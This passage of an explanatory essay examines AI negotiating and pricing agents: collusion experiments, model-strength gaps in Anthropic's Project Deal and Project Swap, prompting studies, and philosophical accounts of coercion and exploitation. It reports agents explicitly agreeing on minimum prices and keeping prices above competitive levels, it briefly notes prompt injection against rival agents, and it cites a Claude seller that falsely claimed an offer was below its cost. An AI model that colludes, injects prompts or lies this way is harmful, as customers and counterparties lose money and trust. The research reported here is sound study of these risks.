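In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 colluded less successfully than GPT-4, but its customers still paid well above the competitive price.

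In Anthropic's August 2026 study, groups of three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, since sellers with identical costs would also match when competing hard. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion, but does not report profits or the number of runs for this game.

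Sellers can also collude by dividing a market to avoid competing with each other. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of each of several products to sell.

### Would this happen in real markets?

In most of these experiments, the sellers used the same model with similar instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that collusion weakens when sellers differ, as real firms usually do. They tested a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in a market like the one above, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 rounds per run.

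Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the current round, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learning program, a language model kept prices only 2–8% above the competitive level. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices, which settled 21% above the competitive level as the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

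Keppo and colleagues also found that collusion became slower and less stable with four sellers and did not take hold with five. They report price increases of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers, measured from the two-seller competitive price of $1.47. More sellers would lower the competitive price, so recalculating it for each number of sellers from their demand formula gives larger increases.

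| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

More competition still helps in these figures, but even five sellers had not reached the competitive price after 1,000 rounds.

Differences between sellers do not always protect customers. When Fish and colleagues gave the two GPT-4 agents different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, perhaps because the instruction also led them to write more about price wars. Keppo and colleagues made their impatient agents ignore the future completely, which is a much stronger change.

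Evidence from real markets is limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This suggests that the effect also occurs outside simulations, and that one seller without an algorithm may be enough to prevent it. Those stations did not use language models, which firms have adopted for pricing too recently to produce much public data. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using generative AI to set fares, but their markets have changing demand, many kinds of ticket, and competitors that enter and leave, which the simulations leave out.

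Collusion between agents can also be hard to prosecute, because antitrust authorities usually have to show that competitors made an agreement. The private negotiations in which Anthropic's agents set minimum prices would leave a record of one. But if two agents each kept prices high for fear of a price war, the prices themselves would be the only evidence.

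## What happens when one side has the better AI negotiator

Nash assumed that both parties bargained equally well, and Rubinstein assumed that players always made their best move. But AI agents differ in skill. A firm can pay for a stronger model than its customers use, or write better instructions for the same model.

A better agent can help its principal by taking more from the other side or by saving deals that would have failed. Suppose ordinary agents in the $40 sale settle at $80 but lose one sale in four, so each principal gains $15 on average. If the seller gets a better agent that raises the price to $90 but loses just as many sales, the seller's average gain rises to $22.50 and the buyer's falls to $7.50. If the agent instead keeps the price at $80 and never loses a sale, each principal gains $20. Studies that report only prices or scores can miss this difference.

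### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for each person's agent and gave each person a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

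Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was an all-Opus one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. They learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after answering a survey.

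Models were assigned to people at random, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each effect was roughly an eighth of that. In an extreme case, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

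The models were assigned at random but the deals were not, so these figures may overstate the effect of the model on price if Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, as Anthropic acknowledges. Simple averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate, probably because the two groups bought different things.

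In the real market, each person averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost someone about $14 in worse prices.

### Gains taken and gains created

The two price estimates largely cancel out when both sides have the stronger model. Suppose a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer would trade an item for $20. If we simply add the estimates, the prices are:

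| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku seller** | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| **Opus seller** | $22.68 | $20.23 |

If Opus cost each side an extra $1 per deal, each would gain by upgrading, whatever the other did. But if both upgraded, they would spend $2 in total and the price would move by 23 cents. This would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the better agents also created new gains.

The two extra deals per person aren't necessarily new gains. When an Opus agent outbids a Haiku agent for a bike, one person has an extra deal and another has one fewer, but the number of bikes sold stays the same. The totals don't suggest that stronger agents increased trade. The real market had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. But these are only four markets, and the number of deals is a poor measure of their value, since an agent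 can make a deal its user doesn't need, as when one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Better evidence of created gains comes from negotiations with a single partner. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a study of which of five leading models negotiates most successfully. This is very probably the study by Bergemann and colleagues on hidden reservation prices, since the number of models and negotiations matches and Bergemann is a Yale economist. The most successful model also closed the most deals, so its principals gained partly from sales that other agents would have lost.

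### A disadvantage that people did not notice

After the experiment, Anthropic asked the employees how fair each deal was, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The employees also ranked their overall results in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings fit this conclusion, but the rankings are weaker evidence because, with only 28 people, a modest preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result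 to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 5% of the time.

These employees also had more information than a real customer would, because they saw their results from all four markets before they ranked them. Someone with one agent sees only one price, so a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has no obvious way to find out that another agent would have got $65. On the other hand, colleagues clearing out their closets may not care about a few dollars, and people might watch more closely if they were selling a house.

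### Weaker agents and broken budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues studied consumer purchases in which AI agents negotiated for both buyer and seller. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, sellers with weaker agents earned up to 14% less profit than when the two agents were equally capable. The typical loss was smaller.

Stanford HAI also describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer, the purchase left the buyer $400 worse off than no deal, whereas ordinary weak bargaining still leaves the buyer with some gain.

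A payment system that rejected any charge above $500 would have prevented this loss, but it would not have made the agent a better bargainer. A stronger seller could still push the price up to $499 for a phone it would have sold for $400.

Some people will face a firm's agent without one of their own. *PieArena* (2026) tests AI agents against people in cases from MBA negotiation courses, and reports that several agents matched or outperformed top business-school students. Customers with no training in negotiation would probably do worse than the students.

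### Knowing what the other side wants

One side may have better information instead of a better model. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term, and in some negotiations they gave an agent a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

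Such a list should be valuable, because a seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior can offer it in return for a higher price. The table gives the average results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who received the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
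| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be.

The two sides' results add up to slightly more when the seller has the list, 1.120 instead of 1.096. But more of those negotiations failed. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in a second experiment from the same study, we can count each failure as zero for both sides. The combined result then falls from about 0.95 to 0.87. (The increase in failures, from 13 to 22 in 100, could also be chance.)

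The agents had understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues checked the reasoning the models wrote before each offer and found that, halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers identified the other side's main priorities with over 70% accuracy. The problem was that agents conceded without getting much in return. Sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for a feature such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice 63–91% of the time, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the car's model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

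The final price depended much more on the first price either agent proposed than on how much the two sides cared about price. Psychologists call this anchoring. Cosentino and colleagues did not assign the opening prices at random, so they cannot be sure that a higher opening caused a higher final price, but evidence from other studies supports this explanation. The most successful model in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations opened with demands far from its own limit. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers showed interest, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

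Cosentino and colleagues then tried to teach the agents to trade concessions by having them write down, before each offer, something they would give up and something they wanted in return. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, this did not bring the deals closer to efficiency, and the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In one transcript, the buyer and seller each proposed a sensible exchange, but the two proposals conflicted. The researchers repeated their experiments with Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and newer models may be better at planning several offers ahead.

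### Warm and dominant agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition based on Axelrod's tournaments to find out how much instructions matter. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Entrants could test their drafts against each other, and they revised them after a preliminary round. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so nobody had a better model.

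In the final round, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer. The lease and the job offer covered several issues. The paper reports over 120,000 negotiations, while MIT Sloan, the business school where most of the researchers work, reports over 180,000.

Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, which they defined as being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in all three negotiations. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more value for the two sides combined.

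In only the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and no longer created significantly more value. Their advantage came mainly from avoiding breakdowns, and there is little sign that they were better at finding trades. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made. Walsh reports in an article for MIT Sloan that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms but were also more likely to end up with no deal.

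Suppose that in the $40 sale, a warm agent gets $18 from each deal and closes 90% of its negotiations, while a dominant agent gets $22 and closes 70%.

| | Agent's average gain | Other side's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm agent** | $16.20 | $19.80 | $36.00 |
| **Dominant agent** | $15.40 | $12.60 | $28.00 |

The warm agent does slightly better for its own principal and much better for the other side. If the dominant agent could reach a deal in 74% of its negotiations, its principal would gain more than the warm agent's principal does, but the two sides' combined gain would still be lower.

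Warmth may not have caused all of the difference in the competition. Entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have prepared them more carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical model included warmth and dominance but no other features of the prompts.

Two other tactics depended on the agents being AI systems. Some entrants told their agents to reason step by step before replying. Others used prompt injection, putting text in a message to trick the other side's agent into doing something its principal would not want. Walsh says both could be very effective. Step-by-step reasoning might help an agent find a better deal for both sides, whereas prompt injection mostly benefits one side at the other's expense. The winning agent combined AI-specific methods with the preparation taught in negotiation courses.

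### Why instructions seemed to matter less at Anthropic

Some Project Deal participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and items from aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

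The adjustment leaves out one way instructions could help. An asking price is itself an instruction, and if opening prices anchor the result, a seller may gain by naming a higher one. But people also ask more for better items, so the $6 may simply reflect that the aggressive sellers owned better items.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September with a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

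| | Project Deal | Project Swap | Negotiation competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Market for used goods | Market for books | Talks between two agents |
| **Models** | Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Varied between runs | GPT-4o-mini only |
| **Source of instructions** | A short interview | Varied by the researchers | Entrants who tested and revised them |
| **Size** | 69 people, 782 deals | Dozens of runs per market | 253 entrants, over 120,000 negotiations |

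These results are compatible with the competition, which could not show whether a better model would have helped more than a better prompt because every entrant had the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues had also chosen GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than other OpenAI models in their early tests. Differences between prompts should have more effect with a model that follows its prompt closely.

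The instructions were also very different. A Project Deal participant might tell Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" and leave the rest to the agent. Competition entrants had five days to test their final prompts and were competing for prizes. Claude did follow instructions about style, but such instructions don't specify what to offer or when to concede. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept this up throughout its negotiations.

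Toughness is also riskier when two agents can deal only with each other. An agent that drives the other away gets nothing, so a prompt that prevents breakdowns has a large effect. In a market with dozens of traders, an agent that drives away one buyer may find another. A seller with several interested buyers also has less need to haggle, because the buyers bid against each other, as they did for the ruby.

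Project Deal was too small to rule out a useful effect of instructions. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about $3 less to about $4 more. Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did ($2.45). The interval for their effect on the chance of selling an item runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 points higher. The estimate for instructions is also less trustworthy than the one for models because people chose their own instructions, while models were assigned at random.

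Project Swap is better evidence that the model matters more than the instructions, because the researchers controlled both. But it compared only the instructions that Anthropic chose to try, and a prompt tested against hundreds of opponents might have a larger effect.

### What the agent learns from its principal

Giving everyone the same strong model would not make everyone equally well represented. Anthropic cites a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which found that people's demographics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. Anthropic considers this finding somewhat at odds with its own result on instructions. Entrants in the competition got different results from the same model, which supports the study's finding on prompting. A marketplace could reduce these differences by offering everyone a well-tested prompt, but people would still have to tell their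 agents what they wanted.

Project Swap measured how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Each participant ranked ten books, and an agent that had seen only a five-minute chat ranked the same books. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. If the agent traded one book for another that it ranked higher, the participant would have preferred to keep the original in about 39% of typical cases.

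The agents in Project Swap traded well given what they knew, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to missing information about the participants. A stronger negotiator would not fix this, because it would only be better at getting books that its principal might not want. Better bargaining skill helps a principal most when price is the only issue, because the agent has less to learn when every seller wants a higher price and every buyer wants a lower one.

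## When is bargaining leverage unfair?

A stronger AI agent, a rival buyer and a threat of violence can all get a seller a better price, but most people would object to only some of these. Suppose the price in the $40 sale rises from $80 to $90 for one of three reasons:

- A rival makes a firm offer of $90, and the first buyer has to match it.
- The seller has bound itself to do $20 of damage to the buyer's property if there is no sale. Doing the damage would cost the seller nothing. This raises the price in the same way as a threat in Nash's variable-threat game.
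- The buyer urgently needs the item and would now pay $120, so splitting the difference gives $90.

The buyer gains $10 in the first two cases and $30 in the third. We can't tell which case is unfair from the price or the buyer's gain alone.

### Terms that both sides accept

One answer is that any terms are legitimate if both sides gain and agree freely. A seller with a rival offer of $90 has no obvious duty to give the first buyer a $10 discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets out a strong version of this view, called the non-worseness claim. If A has a right not to deal with B, a deal that benefits both, has B's consent and harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than no deal. Someone who drives generators into a disaster area and sells them at inflated prices helps the buyers more than someone who stays at home, and we don't usually blame people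 for staying at home.

Brian Barry gave a practical argument for letting terms reflect each side's alternatives. If two parties hire an arbitrator, each will reject anyone likely to give it less than it could get by bargaining directly. An arbitrator acceptable to both therefore has to come close to Nash's solution.

The first and third cases are acceptable under the non-worseness claim. The second is harder to handle, because a buyer who pays $90 under threat is still $10 better off than if the two had never met. Both parties gain despite the threat, so only the requirement of free consent can rule it out.

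### Offers, threats and baselines

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* shaped most later work on what makes consent unfree. Roughly, P coerces Q if P credibly tells Q that P will bring about a bad consequence if Q does something, and Q refrains partly for that reason. But a salesman also attaches a consequence to refusal, since a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday. The usual way to distinguish threats from offers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, is to compare the consequence with a baseline. A threat would leave its target worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it in an alley, but the same words might fairly describe a drug company's offer to a patient.

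Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, and his own example shows why this is ambiguous. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Alan Wertheimer chose the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the person worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

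The seller's demand for $90 in the first case is an offer, because losing the item to a rival leaves the buyer no worse off than the buyer has a right to be. The promise of damage in the second case is a threat on either baseline. The third case depends on whether the seller owes the buyer any help. If A has a duty to rescue a drowning swimmer, "pay me $100,000 or I leave" is a threat, even though A did not push the swimmer in.

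Leverage can also come from blocking someone's alternatives. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island and also stops anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than nothing, but the person has no other options because of the employer. A seller who sabotaged rival offers before naming a price could be criticized for the same reason.

### Rawls and the two musicians

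The philosopher Richard Braithwaite thought game theory could determine which terms are fair. In his example, from *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), a classical pianist, Luke, and a jazz trumpeter, Matthew, live next door to each other and can hear each other play. The table uses a rescaled version of Braithwaite's numbers, with Luke's listed first in each pair.

| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
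|---|---|---|
| **Luke plays** | 1, 2 | 7, 3 |
| **Luke is silent** | 4, 10 | 2, 1 |

Matthew and Luke both do best by taking turns playing, but they disagree over how many evenings each should have. Matthew would rather have both playing at once than silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew would therefore lose less than Luke by carrying out a threat to play every evening. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 26 evenings out of every 43, while Nash's variable-threat game gives him 13 out of every 14. If the disagreement point were silence instead of both playing at once, Nash's rule would give Matthew about 69% of the evenings instead of 93%.

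In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, which has nothing to do with what he deserves. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls thought that Braithwaite needed a morally acceptable starting point and that bargaining theory could not supply one. He later wrote that distribution "to persons according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He instead asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or bargaining position.

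Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his argument applies to the rules under which people bargain. It doesn't imply that every price influenced by leverage is unjust. People who did not know whether they would be buyers or sellers would probably allow sales to the highest bidder and forbid threats of damage. They might also want some protection for buyers in desperate need, such as public aid or price limits in an emergency. But the argument gives little guidance to an agent deciding whether to ask a desperate buyer for $90.

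### Gauthier's starting point

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to keep bargaining as the basis of morality while removing the advantage that comes from threats. Under a condition he adapted from John Locke, nobody may improve their own position through an interaction that leaves someone else worse off than if it had not taken place. Bargaining starts from what each side would have if both had respected this condition. The parties then divide the gains by a rule that, for two people, matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

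Gauthier argued that rational people have a reason to insist on this starting point. He imagined slave owners who offer to free their slaves if the slaves promise to keep serving them. Both sides would be better off without the whips and guards. But once freed, the slaves would have no reason to keep a promise whose terms depended on coercion that had ended. A rising state's promise of restraint has the same problem, except that here the weaker party breaks the deal.

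In the sale, Gauthier's condition rules out the threat of damage, so the price returns to $80. It allows leverage from the rival's offer, because the seller did nothing to the buyer. It also allows the seller to charge the desperate buyer $90, because the seller didn't cause the buyer's need. Some people will find this too harsh. Gauthier also needs an independent account of harm. For example, Matthew's trumpet spoils Luke's evening, but a rule of silence would spoil Matthew's, and it isn't obvious which of them is making the other worse off.

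### Voluntary, beneficial and still exploitative

Wertheimer's best-known work concerns deals that help both sides, involve no threat and still seem wrong. For example, someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, and the hiker gladly pays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a deal is exploitative because it leaves the hiker worse off than a fair deal would, even though the hiker is much better off than with no deal.

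Splitting the surplus equally gives an absurd answer to what the fair deal would have been. Suppose the hiker values survival at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. At a price of $1,000, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus, so an equal split would raise the price to about $500,000. Nash's and Gauthier's rules both give this price if the hiker has the money and values every dollar equally.

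Wertheimer argued that a fair price is the one a hypothetical competitive market would set, where neither side could take advantage of the other's special vulnerability. Locke had proposed something similar in 1695. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because otherwise speculators would buy and resell it, and merchants who could not cover their losses elsewhere would stop trading. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor if anchors normally sell for £100. By this standard, the desperate buyer in the third case has a complaint if similar items usually sell for $80, but the first buyer, who faces a real rival, does not.

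The competitive price works best as a benchmark for fairness when ordinary goods have many sellers. It gives no clear answer for a unique item, and it does not settle whether all pressure is unfair. Someone who forgot their lunch may be willing to pay more for a sandwich, but few people would call the seller an exploiter for charging the usual lunchtime price.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the cause of the need matters. Suppose a thief empties a tourist's hotel room, and the tourist has to sell a phone quickly. The phone might fetch $1,000 with more time, but the tourist will now accept as little as $100, and the only buyer will pay up to $200. Nash's rule gives a price of $150, regardless of the burglary. Hillel Steiner would call a deal exploitative only if an earlier injustice like this one had shifted the terms. Robert Goodin thought that we should protect vulnerable people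 however they became vulnerable. An objection to Steiner's view is that it would not count the hiker as exploited, because no injustice caused the hiker's need.

Most theorists of exploitation, including Wertheimer, have rejected the non-worseness claim, as *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes. By contrast, *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard examples give valid consent, so those deals are not wrong if valid consent makes a deal permissible. The claim is still important as a warning, because a rule that makes sellers charge a fair price or stay away may lead them to stay away, which would be worst for the hiker.

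### How people respond to unequal offers

In theory, the proposer in an ultimatum game has all the leverage, because both players get nothing if the responder refuses the only offer. German students in the first experiment, by Werner Güth and colleagues (1982), offered a little over a third of the money on average, and the most common offer was an even split. In later experiments in industrial countries, average offers were usually about 40–50%, and responders often rejected offers below 20%.

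Proposers don't have to be generous to behave this way. Suppose they are dividing $40, and responders' minimum acceptable offers are spread evenly between $0 and $20. A proposer who offers $10 keeps $30 half the time, for an average of $15. One who offers $20 always keeps $20, and no other offer does better. Because responders are willing to refuse low offers, the proposer gains no advantage from making the only offer. If responders' minimums ran only from $0 to $10, the best offer would be $10.

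People judge an offer partly by what else the proposer could have offered. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) had proposers choose between two divisions, one of which gave them 8 and the responder 2. Responders rejected this division 44% of the time when the alternative was 5 each, but only 9% when the alternative gave the proposer all 10. A simple dislike of inequality can't explain the difference, because the division they rejected was equally unequal in both cases.

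Norms also vary between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, and average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected low offers. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people rejected some offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

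Refusing an offer means giving up more money when the stakes are high. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the ultimatum game in north-east India with sums of up to 20,000 rupees, about $400 at the time, and designed the instructions to encourage low offers. As the sum grew, responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost no offers. The threat to walk away restrains a proposer only if the responder can bear the consequences of carrying it out, which a desperate buyer like the lost hiker can't.

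An AI agent that accepts any profitable deal gives up this protection too.

### What lawyers may say

Professions that negotiate for others have had to turn some of these ideas into rules. In the United States, states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to anyone other than the client. The rule also requires lawyers to disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure.

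Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer useful information to the other side, although a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement. The official comment on the rule also allows for puffery, since by convention negotiators do not ordinarily treat estimates of value, or claims about what a client would accept, as statements of material fact.

The owner's lawyer could therefore say that the owner won't take less than $90, knowing that the owner would take $60, but could not invent a rival who had offered $90. The difference can be slight. In an example from a 2006 American Bar Association opinion, an employer's lawyer makes a false statement of fact by saying that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing that it would cost $20. The Claude Sonnet 5 seller made the same kind of claim when it described an offer of $25 as below its cost, which was $22.40. If it had said only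 that it wouldn't accept $25, that would have been puffing.

The rules on threats also depend on a baseline. According to a 1992 opinion from the association, a lawyer settling a civil claim may raise the possibility of criminal charges if the charges relate to the claim and are well founded, and if the lawyer doesn't suggest any improper influence over prosecutors. A threat to make up charges would fail this test.

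The rules limit how lawyers obtain a result far more than the result itself, and they don't require a lawyer to leave the other side a fair share. They also leave the decision to settle to the client, whereas the agents in Project Deal closed sales that their principals had no chance to approve.

### Anthropic's questions for law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, cites two people familiar with the company's thinking, who said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. The uses range from haggling over goods to negotiating a salary. Anthropic declined to comment.

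One idea was for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user during talks, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account, describes the aim as "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other on behalf of people with conflicting goals.

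Results from Anthropic's book market suggest that a principal may lose little if their agent shows restraint. Half of the 201 participants' agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had to try to get everyone, not just their own participant, a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly took a less preferred book so that every agent could get one. But these were colleagues swapping books they wanted to give away, and ruthlessness might help more in negotiations over a salary or a house.

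Anthropic's researchers also looked at the duties of human representatives such as American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Outside tests would be valuable because people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not seem to notice their losses, so regulators could not rely on complaints. But certification would not make agents equally strong. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the prompt-writing competition, told the Financial Times that good agents could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, but could widen the gap if the best ones go mainly to those with the most resources.

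### The same fairness rule, but no deal

Suppose two principals want to be fair and give their agents the same rule. They may still miss a good deal, as Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows with a model of a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the item's value, and the buyer insists on a share σ. Each agent applies its rule to its own estimate of the value, mS for the seller's agent and mB for the buyer's. They can trade only if

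(1 − η)mS ≤ (1 − σ)mB.

If both principals choose the same share, the sale fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate.

One of Xie's examples, converted to dollars, shows how often this can happen. A software licence costs nothing to supply and is worth either $100 or $300 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's data indicate the right value 78% of the time, and the buyer's data 72% of the time. Both rules leave the buyer 20%.

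| Data point to | Seller's estimate | Seller asks | Buyer's estimate | Buyer pays at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High value** | $256 | $204.80 | $244 | $195.20 |
| **Low value** | $144 | $115.20 | $156 | $124.80 |

If the purchasing agent uses only its own estimate, the sale fails whenever the seller's data indicate a high value, which is half the time. The seller's better data are enough to cause this, because they put the seller's high estimate above any estimate the buyer can reach alone.

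Evidence about the seller's data might save the sale. If the seller's data pointed to a high value and the buyer's to a low one, and each could see the other's result, both would estimate the value at about $216 and agree on a price of about $173. A certificate that the seller had followed its rule would not save the sale, since the seller did follow it.

Proof of conduct helps when a buyer can't check how the seller sets prices. In another of Xie's numerical examples, such a buyer demands 25% of the value, and the seller charges whatever brings in the most. The buyer demands only 5% when it can verify that the seller has restrained itself, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of verification. Sellers may still provide too little verification, because they don't count what it saves the buyer, or too much, when it helps them justify a higher price.

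Promising the buyer a fixed share of the value may be the wrong rule when the buyer is in desperate need. Both agents would agree that water is worth $1 million to a lost hiker, but a promise to leave the hiker 20% of that value would still permit a price of $800,000.
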